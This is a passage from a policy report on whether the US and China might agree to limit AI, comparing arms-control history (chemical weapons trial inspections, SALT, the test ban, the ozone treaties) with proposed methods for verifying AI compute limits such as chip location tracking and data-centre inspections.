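The bills will also lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January, and their sponsors would then have to introduce them again. A smaller measure to put the existing testing centre into law and authorise its funding passed a House committee in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but it stalled, as did many others. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the eleven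 bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor.

### Who would negotiate limits on AI

No government has announced a team charged with negotiating limits on AI in general. The nearest exception is in Geneva, where delegates have been asked to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons. Their task covers only one military use of AI and leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding.

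The American body closest to the Verification Panel is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up in the autumn. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Bessent and Vice President Vance (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). It therefore brings the official who talks to China together with people responsible for intelligence. But its main job is domestic. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) describes it as carrying out a safety accord between the White House and six AI developers, and Clayton may let the industry set up its own standards body. The Force has told developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes that it has no statutory authority, so a later president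 could drop it as easily as Nixon dropped Johnson's plans.

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Chinese and US officials held their September session on AI during the eighth round of economic and trade consultations. Using the trade forum had practical advantages, since the negotiators already knew each other and had a schedule. But a dispute over tariffs or chips could cancel the AI talks, and trade officials are unlikely to be experts on testing AI models.

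The trade side has moved further. The two governments agreed in May to create a Board of Trade, which first met by video on 13 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The board already had a working group on agriculture, which was due to meet for the first time soon afterwards. If the AI incident channel took as long, about six months, it would start work in late March 2027. Nobody has said publicly who will staff the channel. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides will draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, but on AI it reports only Xi's call for closer coordination on safety risks.

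Goodby and Koplow's *An ambitious arms control agenda requires a new organization* argues for a dedicated American agency partly because White House staff have too many crises to handle. That problem is acute for AI, since Bessent is also responsible for the Treasury and for trade talks with China. Appointing a full-time head of delegation for AI, with technical staff and written instructions, would be a better sign of either government's serious intent than another summit statement, but it would not show whether the other government wanted the same limits.

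## Verification tested before signature

Negotiators can agree on what a treaty should forbid years before their governments believe they would catch a rival breaking it. Some governments have therefore tried out the checks before signing, by showing foreign diplomats a weapons depot or letting inspectors practise at a chemical plant.

### Why governments want proof and fear inspection

A government that keeps a ban while its rival secretly breaks it can end up worse off than with no ban at all. It does not have to be certain of catching a cheat, as long as the risk of exposure makes cheating a bad bet. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for checking AI agreements, borrows a rule for this from cryptography. Cheating does not pay when

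$$p \times C > G$$

where $p$ is the chance of detection, $C$ is what the cheat loses if caught, and $G$ is the expected gain from cheating. If getting caught costs four times as much as cheating gains, any detection chance above one in four is enough. With some weapons the gain is so large that even a 90 percent chance would not reassure anyone, because a few hidden ones might decide a war.

Inspections that make cheating easier to detect also tend to reveal other information. In the 1950s the United States wanted controls on nuclear testing in place before it signed a ban, because it thought a closed society could test in secret. Richards and Zavales recount that the Soviet Union replied that inspections without a prior treaty commitment would help American spies. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this trade-off explains why arms control is so rare. Monitoring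 has to reveal enough to expose cheating but not enough to help an attacker, and for many weapons nobody has found a method that does both. A trial inspection tests whether a possible method works at a site with real guards and secrets.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Some ingredients of nerve gas also go into pesticides and other civilian products, and a satellite photograph cannot show which of them a factory is making. A ban on chemical weapons therefore needed inspectors in company plants as well as army depots.

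In April 1984, Vice President George H. W. Bush presented an American draft treaty banning chemical weapons in Geneva. Paul Walker, writing for the Arms Control Association, dates serious international negotiation from that presentation, which came a month after a UN report on Iraqi chemical attacks. Under the draft, a party that suspected cheating could demand an inspection at short notice of any site the other government owned or controlled. Soviet officials objected that this would open their whole economy to inspection, since the state owned all the factories, while exempting private American companies. They rejected the draft at once, and some critics suspected that the US government had counted on a refusal. Delegates nevertheless used it as the basis of a joint document, the "rolling text". They put brackets around disputed wording as they revised it, so an outsider could follow the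 talks by seeing which brackets had been removed.

In August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted challenge inspections with no right of refusal. That October the Soviet Union showed delegates munitions and a mobile destruction unit at Shikhany, a military site it had kept secret, and in November the United States hosted a Soviet delegation at its depot in Utah. But in December the United States began making new chemical munitions for the first time since 1969. An observer at the end of 1987 could have found good evidence both for and against a coming treaty.

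Governments now had to find out whether the inspections would work in industry. From 1988, more than a dozen held trial inspections at civilian plants and reported the results in Geneva. The American trial, in February 1989, took place at a privately owned plant, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CWC Timeline*. The trials generally suggested that inspectors could check a plant without exposing its trade secrets if everyone agreed beforehand which records and samples the inspectors needed.

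Bernauer singles out 1989 as a year of rapid progress in *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide written during the talks. A conference in Paris that January condemned the use of chemical weapons. In September, government officials met chemical companies in Canberra, where the companies' representatives promised to help bring about a ban. The companies would be subject to inspections, so their consent removed a likely source of opposition at home. Days later, the American and Soviet foreign ministers signed a memorandum in Wyoming on exchanging data about their stocks and visiting each other's sites. In June 1990 the two presidents agreed to stop production and, as VOA reports, to begin destroying 80 percent of their stocks. That agreement never entered into force, but it showed that the two largest owners of chemical weapons were willing to give up most of them.

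Challenge inspections became harder to accept as they became more likely. After Moscow agreed to them, American officials had to consider Soviet inspectors at their own secret sites. Britain ran practice challenge inspections at military bases and concluded that a host could protect its secrets by covering equipment and negotiating which rooms inspectors entered. Cooper (1990), a technical adviser to the British delegation, recalls in *Inspections on Request* that negotiators had first imagined challenge inspections as dramatic measures of last resort, and describes the difficulty of agreeing on their scope. In July 1991 the United States, which had asked for the most intrusive inspections in 1984, joined Britain, Australia and Japan in proposing a softer version that let the host government bargain over access. Spain submitted its report on a trial challenge inspection to the Conference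 on Disarmament as late as June 1992.

The largest remaining obstacle was a pair of US demands that had little to do with inspection. The United States wanted to keep 2 percent of its stocks until every country able to make chemical weapons had joined, and to reserve the right to retaliate with them. Many developing countries objected to a treaty that would leave some members armed. On 13 May 1991, soon after the Gulf War, Bush gave up both demands and called for a treaty within a year. Australia offered a compromise text in March 1992, and the conference adopted the final version that September.

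| Step | Date | Time before signature | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| US draft treaty | April 1984 | 8 years 9 months | Full text, rejected by Moscow |
| Soviet acceptance of challenge inspections | August 1987 | 5 years 5 months | A speech in Geneva |
| Visit to Shikhany | October 1987 | 5 years 3 months | Foreign delegates at a formerly secret site |
| US trial inspection | February 1989 | 3 years 11 months | A rehearsal at a private plant |
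| Canberra conference; Wyoming memorandum | September 1989 | 3 years 4 months | Industry support; a promise to exchange data |
| US–Soviet destruction agreement | June 1990 | 2 years 7 months | A signed text |
| US concessions | May 1991 | 1 year 8 months | A presidential statement with a target date |

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), a fact sheet from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes it as the most comprehensive disarmament treaty ever negotiated. *The Compliance Provisions* explains that challenge inspections may take place at any site in any member state. The host may protect sensitive equipment and papers, and has up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them inside the perimeter.

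The trials gave several years' warning of a treaty but did not show when it would come. Most ended before the United States dropped its demand to keep a reserve, and the treaty followed twenty months later. Trials can also fail to produce an agreement, as they did with the biological verification protocol. Nor do they prove good faith. While delegates were touring Shikhany, Soviet chemists, some at a laboratory in the same town, were developing a new family of nerve agents, later known as Novichok.

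### SALT and what satellites could count

SALT's limits were designed around verification methods that already existed. An American satellite returned its first usable film of Soviet territory in August 1960, and that one flight photographed more of the country than all previous American spy plane flights combined. The Soviet Union objected to spying from space and in 1962 proposed banning it. In September 1963, with its own satellites in orbit, it dropped the objection at the United Nations. This was a public sign, more than eight years before SALT I, that both governments might tolerate the surveillance they later relied on to verify it.

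Each of the 1972 agreements has an article on national technical means, the diplomatic term for a state's own satellites and sensors. Each side may use its own to check the other's compliance, and must not interfere with the other side's or deliberately hide things from them. Relying on these means avoided the Soviet objection to inspectors and exposed little that the satellites had not already detected.

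Satellite monitoring also determined what the agreements could limit. A missile silo takes many months to dig and cannot move, and a missile submarine spends a long time in a shipyard, so satellites could count both. SALT I froze the number of silos and submarine launch tubes. It did not limit missiles in storage or the number of warheads on each missile, because a satellite cannot see inside a nose cone. One of the American packages that the Soviets rejected in April 1970 would have banned missiles with several independently aimed warheads, but it required inspections on Soviet soil. With no such ban, the number of warheads on American long-range missiles rose severalfold during the 1970s.

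The SALT II treaty, signed in 1979, partly solved the problem of counting warheads that nobody could see. It counted every missile of a type that had ever been tested with multiple warheads as carrying them, because flight tests could be observed from outside. This may be the most useful lesson for AI, since satellites can photograph a data centre's buildings but not the work done inside them.

### Seismic trials and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty

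The network of control posts that experts designed in 1958 was never built, but seismologists did not need it. American and Soviet research programmes that began in about 1960 improved the instruments, and by the late 1960s, according to Richards and Zavales, monitoring had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963. No comprehensive treaty followed for another quarter of a century. Richards and Zavales note that experts can say how small an explosion they would detect, but that whether this is good enough is a political question.

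In 1976 the Geneva disarmament conference set up a group of scientific experts, who ran international exchanges of seismic data in 1984 and 1991 and began a much larger one in January 1995. In July 1986 American scientists working with an environmental organisation and the Soviet Academy of Sciences installed seismometers near the main Soviet test site. In 1988 the American and Soviet governments ran the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Twenty-one months later they signed new verification rules for their 1974 treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, and the treaty then entered into force.

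The trials took place before the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996. The treaty's monitoring network, planned at 337 stations and laboratories, is mostly complete. It detected all six of North Korea's announced tests from 2006 to 2017, including the first, which was smaller than a kiloton. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) contrasts this entirely remote network with the intrusive inspections of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

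The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force thirty years after signature. It requires ratification by 44 named states. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, the US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Some American senators still doubted that the monitoring network would catch every small test, but many also wanted to keep the option of testing. On-site inspections might resolve the doubt about small tests, but they can begin only after the treaty enters into force.

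Kennedy and Khrushchev apparently wanted a complete nuclear test ban but could not agree on how to verify it. Their successors had the means to verify a ban, but too few governments wanted one. Panda and McKeon conclude that politics has been a bigger obstacle to nuclear verification than technology, and they expect the same with AI.

### What checks on AI would have to find

Checks on AI would mainly have to show whether developers respect the proposed ceilings on training compute. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requiring approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴. They think this can be checked because advanced AI development needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. The task would be demanding, because a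 thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and are busy half the time would reach the ceiling in roughly three weeks. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

A verifier therefore has to know where the chips are and what they are used for. Satellites help with the first task. Since late 2025 the research group Epoch AI has estimated the capacity of large data centres from satellite photographs, cooling equipment and building permits. But a thousand chips fit in an ordinary building, and no photograph shows whether a large site is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

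Verification requirements also depend on who has to be convinced. Panda and McKeon distinguish the International Atomic Energy Agency's checks on civilian nuclear programmes inside a country from checks that rival states make on each other's weapons, and complain that AI proposals often confuse the two. A national regulator can demand a company's records and can usually trust the chips it buys, whereas China has little reason to trust self-reported data from an American chip.

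### Finding the chips

The leading method for locating chips measures delay. A server at a known place sends a coded question, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply after time $t$ means that the chip is at most

$$d = \frac{c \times t}{2}$$

away, where $c$ is the speed of light. A reply after ten milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres, which is enough to tell Singapore from Beijing. A slow network can make a chip seem further away than it is but never closer. The check fails if someone extracts the key and answers from another machine, and it does not reveal who is using the chip over the internet.

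*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, judges this method the most robust when physical inspections follow up its leads, but warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. It recommends a testing period in which companies choose their own methods, and a certified third party to run the servers.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association publicly described the tracking rules in the proposed Chip Security Act as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately that it could do what the bill required, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

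Nvidia made its Fleet Intelligence monitoring software generally available in May, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). On 30 November it made the software compulsory for newer cloud companies outside the United States. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location from communication delays and other measurements. This is the largest practical trial of any AI verification method so far, but the software runs on the customer's own servers, and customers determined to smuggle chips are the most likely to tamper with it.

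Congress may soon go further. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. According to OODA Loop's *US Embeds Trackers in AI Chip Shipments to Catch Diversions to China*, American investigators have also hidden trackers in selected shipments. The trackers can help them build criminal cases, but Nvidia's chief executive acknowledged to senators that smuggling has continued.

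*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) presents export enforcement as a chance to test tools that a later international agreement could use. Reconnaissance satellites are a partial precedent, since the United States built them to spy and later used them to check a treaty. But both superpowers had satellites by 1972, whereas China has no comparable way to locate American chips, and Nvidia's software does not cover chips made by Huawei. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking functions in one of its chips. For now, chip tracking is better evidence that the United States is determined to restrict China than that the two countries will reach an agreement.

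### Declarations and inspections

Governments have already tried making AI developers declare large training runs. A US executive order required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ operations from early 2024 until President Trump revoked it a year later. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers, stresses that self-reporting cannot replace outside checks.

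In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a more detailed form of declaration, in which companies would log every use of their chips and publish the share that goes to research on stronger models. In their example, this share falls from 66 percent to 20 percent during an agreed slowdown. They concede that companies could cheat the basic version, but believe that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent.

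*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as deployable now, though too labour-intensive for continuous monitoring. The highest level of audit, with short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample chips and monitoring for active deception, is not yet feasible. No public record shows American or Chinese officials inspecting an AI data centre in the other's country, so AI has had no known equivalent of the visit to Shikhany.

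### Checking what the chips do

Many AI chips can already produce a signed statement of the software they are running. To rely on that statement, a rival government would have to trust that the manufacturer had hidden nothing in the chip, and manufacturers can conceal alterations that even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal. Nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with very simple devices, according to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*.

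That draft proposes monitoring the cables instead. A passive splitter on each cable copies the light passing through it, and a simple device turns the traffic into short codes called hashes. Only the hashes leave the building, and the operator stores the data. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator must produce the matching data inside a sealed computing facility on the site. The facility checks the data, partly by rerunning some of the work, and releases only an answer in a format both sides have agreed on. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) sets out the method for recording the traffic.

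Random sampling makes a low rate of checking effective. If inspectors examine a fraction $s$ of all jobs and would recognise a forbidden one, their chance of catching at least one of $n$ forbidden jobs is

$$1 - (1 - s)^n$$

If the verifier examines one job in a hundred, a cheat who runs 300 forbidden jobs has about a 95 percent chance of being caught. A large, long training run would involve many such jobs. The method does not cover data centres the verifier does not know about. A mismatch might also come from a faulty chip, so the two governments would need an agreed way to investigate before accusing each other.

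Engineers have begun to build parts of this system. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026) describes the company's pilot, which uses network taps and repeated computation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It also describes a testbed that the start-up Lucid Computing runs on H100 servers, where a government-funded team has authority over the test plan and tries to defeat the checks. The team is to publish failures as well as successes, which is a useful safeguard because the companies testing the tools also hope to see them adopted.

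| Method | What it can show | Tried by December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating chips | Whether a chip is roughly where it should be | Nvidia, on more than 100,000 chips | Working at scale; smuggling continues |
| Declarations | What developers admit to | United States, 2024–25; European Union | US order revoked; EU rule in place |
| Data centre inspections | Which chips are on a site | No known US–Chinese visit | Judged feasible |
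| Network taps and repeated computation | What the chips did | Amodo and Lucid Computing | Pilots still running |

David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judges in the review *Recent work on AI workload verification* that tools of this last kind are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Once ready, the tools would allow the centres to reopen, so on this view better verification mainly makes an agreement less disruptive. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* also argues that a workable scheme for data centres is possible, with special-purpose hardware and a jointly verified centre for running the checks, but predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in weapons. That is a bad sign for the instrument on autonomous weapons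 that governments have agreed to draft.

Demand for these tools is growing. In July 2026 leading figures at the main AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools for slowing AI development together (Fortune, 2026). *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, calls for mutually trusted research on verification methods. Neither government has yet tested such a method on the other's territory. Governments ran the chemical weapons trials with a joint draft already in front of them, whereas companies and researchers are running the AI pilots to prepare for limits that neither Washington nor Beijing has proposed.

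## Changes in power, cost and leadership

Expert meetings, new agencies and trial inspections may all result from a shift in governments' interests. On this view, the same shift leads governments to sign agreements, and it happens because a rival has caught up, a weapon or product is no longer worth its cost, or a new leader wants something different. Officials who notice the shift commission studies, hire staff and let scientists travel before the treaty is signed, but it would have been signed without these steps.

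SALT is a good test of this explanation because several other signals appeared years before the talks. By the end of 1964 the United States had an arms control agency and working reconnaissance satellites, and American scientists had begun making the case against missile defence to Soviet colleagues. The talks began only five years later, which suggests these signals were not enough.

### From Johnson's freeze proposal to the Moscow summit

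In January 1964 President Johnson suggested to the Geneva disarmament committee that the United States and the Soviet Union explore a verified freeze on their strategic missiles, bombers and defences. The United States then had about four times as many long-range missiles, so a freeze would have made its lead permanent. Soviet delegates dismissed the idea as inspection without disarmament.

The subject came up again three years later, after American intelligence had found the Soviet Union building a missile defence around Moscow. On 2 March 1967 Johnson announced that Premier Kosygin was willing to discuss limits on both offensive and defensive weapons, but the Soviet government would not set a date for talks. Johnson pressed Kosygin for one when they met that June at Glassboro, New Jersey. McNamara argued there that defences would only drive each side to build more warheads. Kosygin replied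 that defences saved lives and that offensive weapons were the real danger.

Moscow agreed to talks a year later, and Johnson announced them on 1 July 1968 at the signing of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The White House was about to announce a summit as well when the Soviet ambassador told Johnson on the evening of 20 August about the invasion of Czechoslovakia.

The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia explains only about five months of the delay to the strategic arms talks, although most accounts give it as the cause. On 20 January 1969, the day Nixon took office, the Soviet foreign ministry said it was ready to start. Nixon waited ten more months, and the delegations met in Helsinki on 17 November. According to Cameron, Nixon and Kissinger hoped to use the prospect of talks to get Soviet help over Vietnam, and Nixon also wanted as many weapons programmes as possible under way to bargain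 with.

The talks soon stalled. The Soviet side wanted a treaty on missile defences, where American technology was ahead, while the Americans wanted to stop the growth of the Soviet missile force. By late 1970 Nixon had little to show for his efforts on Vietnam or China and needed a success, so the White House sped up the arms talks. Under the framework agreement of 20 May 1971, Moscow would get its treaty on defences and Washington would get "certain measures" on offensive weapons. Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed agreements on both a year later.

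### When parity became visible

The International Institute for Strategic Studies in London published yearly estimates of both forces. The table gives its counts of long-range missile launchers, rounded to the nearest ten.

| Year | US, on land | US, on submarines | Soviet, on land | Soviet, on submarines | Soviet total as share of US total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 830 | 420 | 190 | 110 | 24% |
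| 1965 | 850 | 500 | 220 | 110 | 24% |
| 1966 | 900 | 590 | 290 | 110 | 27% |
| 1967 | 1,050 | 660 | 570 | 110 | 40% |
| 1968 | 1,050 | 660 | 860 | 120 | 57% |
| 1969 | 1,050 | 660 | 1,030 | 200 | 72% |
| 1970 | 1,050 | 660 | 1,300 | 300 | 94% |
| 1971 | 1,050 | 660 | 1,510 | 450 | 115% |
| 1972 | 1,050 | 660 | 1,530 | 500 | 119% |

People outside government could foresee the Soviet Union catching up with the United States in missile launchers. Early in 1968 McNamara told Congress that Soviet land-based launchers had roughly doubled in a year, from about 340 to 720, while the American total had levelled off. The Soviet Union nearly matched the United States in land-based launchers in 1969, and between 1970 and 1971 it overtook the United States in land- and submarine-based launchers combined.

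Moscow therefore agreed to talk before it reached parity. It had a little over half as many missiles as the United States, but its new silos were already under construction and Washington had stopped adding to its own. By then a limit no longer threatened to keep the Soviet Union in second place. The trend was visible about five years before the treaty was signed, earlier than most signals, but it could not be used to predict the year of the treaty.

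"Parity" also depends on what you count. The table leaves out long-range bombers, of which the United States had more than three times as many, and warheads, where the American lead was about to grow.

### The cost and doubtful value of missile defence

In September 1967 McNamara announced a light missile defence called Sentinel. He expected it to cost about $5 billion and justified it as protection against China. He rejected a heavy system against Soviet attack, which he estimated would cost about $40 billion, mainly for the reason he had given Kosygin at Glassboro.

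Many physicists doubted that even the smaller system would work. In *Scientific American* in March 1968, Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin explained how an attacker could hide warheads among cheap decoys, or blind the defender's radars by exploding a warhead high in the atmosphere. Suburban residents near Boston, Chicago and Seattle protested against plans to put nuclear-armed interceptors nearby. In March 1969 Nixon moved the defences away from the cities to guard missile silos, and renamed the system Safeguard.

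The Senate approved Safeguard's funding that August by a single vote. Cameron treats the vote as a turning point. Nixon had wanted the system as a bargaining chip, but the vote showed him how hard it would be to start any new nuclear programme to offset the Soviet build-up. The Soviet Union also had doubts about missile defence, and finished only about half of the interceptor launchers it had planned around Moscow.

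The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each side two defensive sites. The United States completed one, in North Dakota, in 1975, and Congress voted to shut it down within months. The United States was ahead in this technology when it accepted a permanent limit on it, but Congress barely supported what the country gave up.

### What each side hoped to win

If both governments had measured power the same way and expected the same future, the side that expected its position to improve would have refused a freeze because it stood to lose from one. A change in the balance of power therefore cannot explain an agreement by itself. Both sides must also gain from the agreement, by saving money or reducing a danger, or disagree about which weapons matter.

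The five-year agreement on offensive weapons that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 allowed the Soviets 1,618 land-based launchers and up to 950 on submarines, compared with about 1,050 and 710 for the Americans. Cameron cites the historian Vladislav Zubok's view that Moscow wanted to convert its new strength into "the coin of international diplomacy and prestige". The Nixon administration argued that the United States would still lead in warheads, with about 3,200 independently aimed ones expected when the agreement expired.

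The historian John Maurer goes further and argues that the United States used the talks to compete. In his account, which Cameron follows, Nixon capped the Soviet build-up, calmed opposition to nuclear weapons at home, and shifted the arms race toward technology, where Americans were strongest. The administration went ahead with a new land-based missile, the Trident submarine missile and the B-1 bomber, partly to win over the Pentagon and conservatives, but some remained unconvinced. Senator Henry Jackson thought Nixon had given away too much, and Nixon privately shared many of his critics' doubts.

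A government in negotiations may need new weapons programmes to persuade its own military to accept the treaty, so these programmes are not a reliable sign of bad faith or that the talks will fail. They also make it hard for a forecaster to tell whether a government is bargaining or simply building weapons.

The interest-shift explanation explains SALT's timing well but its content less well. The expert meetings and institutions of 1964 led to no talks until the missile balance changed and Congress turned against missile defence. But the missile counts did not require the superpowers to give up most missile defences. Scientists had been proposing that to both governments for years, though their influence in Moscow is uncertain, and Kissinger relied on prepared studies of what satellites could check.

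### DuPont and the price of giving up CFCs

In the ozone talks, the comparable shift took place inside companies. DuPont, the American chemical firm that sold CFCs under the name Freon, made about half of the American supply and a quarter of the world's. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue, roughly $600 million a year, so it could lose the business without endangering the company, unlike some smaller producers and the firms that built refrigerators around the chemicals.

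DuPont promised in the mid-1970s to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they endangered health. It also spent about $15 million looking for substitutes, but wound down the work around 1980, when new American regulation looked unlikely. The company had found chemicals that would work, but they would have cost several times as much as CFCs, and no customer would pay extra unless forced to.

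In September 1986 the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of American producers and users, endorsed an international limit on the growth of CFC production. Within two weeks DuPont told its customers that it supported a worldwide limit, and it restarted its research on substitutes. A few months earlier, industry representatives had said that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol a year after the industry changed its position.

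Historians and economists disagree about why DuPont supported a treaty limiting CFCs. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, in *There's Money in the Air* (1997), argue that the company saw a commercial opportunity. CFCs were a cheap commodity with thin margins. A treaty would raise the price of the remaining supply and create demand for new, more profitable chemicals, which DuPont, with its laboratories, was well placed to make. European officials suspected at the time that American firms already had substitutes.

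The sequence of events counts against the strong version of this argument, that DuPont supported a ban in order to profit from substitutes. DuPont had dropped its research on substitutes for about five years, which would be odd if it was planning to profit from a ban. ICI, its British competitor, brought the main replacement to market at about the same time as DuPont. DuPont also resisted the deep cuts that the American delegation wanted in 1987, although a firm hoping to sell substitutes should have welcomed them.

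The prospect of regulation explains DuPont's action in 1986 better than profit does. The company already faced possible American controls, from the lawsuit settlement and from Congress, and an international limit would at least bind its foreign competitors too. Profit helps explain why DuPont could accept such a limit, but not why it acted when it did.

Scientific evidence had its clearest effect later. On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the evidence did not justify a dramatic cut in emissions. On 15 March an international panel of scientists reported that ozone had already thinned over the northern mid-latitudes. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether, although neither the rules nor the market had changed since Heckert's statement.

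The American government's interests were fairly clear by then. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol's cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion over several generations and bring benefits of more than a trillion dollars even if no other country joined, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. A government with estimates like these has a reason to lead whatever its rivals do. The ozone treaties are therefore a poor guide to problems in which the first country to act may lose an advantage.

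A change of personnel also mattered. The United States joined the governments seeking an aerosol ban after William Ruckelshaus replaced Anne Gorsuch, who had shown little interest in controls, as head of the Environmental Protection Agency in 1983. New leaders are easy to observe, but they arrive too often to predict much. Brezhnev and Kosygin took over from Khrushchev in October 1964 and left the freeze proposal unchanged. Nixon's arrival delayed SALT. Gorbachev came to power in March 1985 and signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles 33 months later. In between, he reversed several positions that his predecessors had defended in public, and those reversals were much better evidence of a coming treaty than his appointment.

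### When monitoring defeats an agreement both sides want

Sometimes interests converge but no treaty follows. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman note that an arms race costs both sides money and often leaves the balance unchanged, so both should prefer to agree on that balance and keep the money. They explain the lack of agreements by a trade-off in monitoring. Transparency lets each side check the other's compliance, but it "might also reveal vulnerabilities" that the other side could exploit in an arms race or a war (quoted in Lamberth and Scharre, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*).

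A simple version of the argument adds a second condition to the rule that cheating should not pay. An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring $m$ satisfies both

$$p(m) \times C > G \quad \text{and} \quad V(m) < S$$

$C$ is still what a state loses if it is caught cheating and $G$ is still what it gains by cheating, but the chance of detection $p(m)$ now depends on the monitoring. $V(m)$ is the damage a state suffers because its rival has learned where and how to strike it, and $S$ is what the state saves by ending the race.

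Suppose each side gains 10 from ending the race and loses 10 if caught cheating. Satellites detect half of all violations and expose the watched side to a loss of 2. Inspectors at military bases detect 90% but expose it to a loss of 15. If cheating gains 4, satellites are enough to deter it, because the expected penalty is 5 (0.5 × 10), and an agreement is possible. If cheating gains 7, satellites are too weak, and the loss of 15 from inspectors is more than the 10 gained from the agreement. Both sides would be better off without the race, but they have no acceptable way to check that it has stopped.

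Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on Iraq's internal deliberations over United Nations weapons inspections in the 1990s. Saddam Hussein's government feared that inspectors would help the United States attack Iraq. Later reports that American intelligence had used the inspections for its own purposes gave that fear some basis.

The theory also connects monitoring to the balance of power. In 1964 the Soviet Union had about 190 land-based missiles, many of them unprotected, so a detailed map of them would have been close to a target list. By 1972 it had about 1,500, mostly in hardened silos, and more at sea, so a rival gained much less by knowing where they were. The growth of the Soviet force may therefore have made an agreement easier to check as well as fairer to Moscow. The theory doesn't fit the timing perfectly, since the Soviet government stopped objecting to satellites in 1963, when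 it was still far behind.

Arms control may be rare simply because governments want the weapons. Lamberth and Scharre point out that governments have banned chemical weapons but not nuclear ones, which are far more horrible, because nuclear weapons are uniquely effective politically. Several bans also have no inspections, including those on landmines and cluster munitions. Coe and Vaynman can answer that cheating on these bans gains little, so weak monitoring is enough. For weapons that might decide a war, both explanations predict that arms control will fail, so failures alone cannot show which explanation is right.

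### The American lead in AI

The United States has a very large lead over China in chips and a much smaller one in model performance. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and that the gap will narrow to 11 times in 2028. AI chips need this memory to feed data to their processors, and a shortage of it limits how many chips Huawei can make. But Nvidia also gets more computing power from each unit of memory, nearly three times as much now and about nine times as much in 2028. Together, these figures imply that Nvidia produces roughly 200 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026 and will produce roughly 100 times as much in 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* similarly finds that even if Huawei's output rose a hundredfold by 2027, it would still be less than half of Nvidia's.

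These figures cover only new production. Chinese companies also buy some Nvidia chips legally, smuggle others and rent computing power abroad, so the gap in large data centres is smaller. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia at the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, rising to 141,000 in early 2028. The site is one of China's largest AI data centres, and Epoch AI estimates that it has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

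Estimates of the gap in models range from a few percent to nine months:

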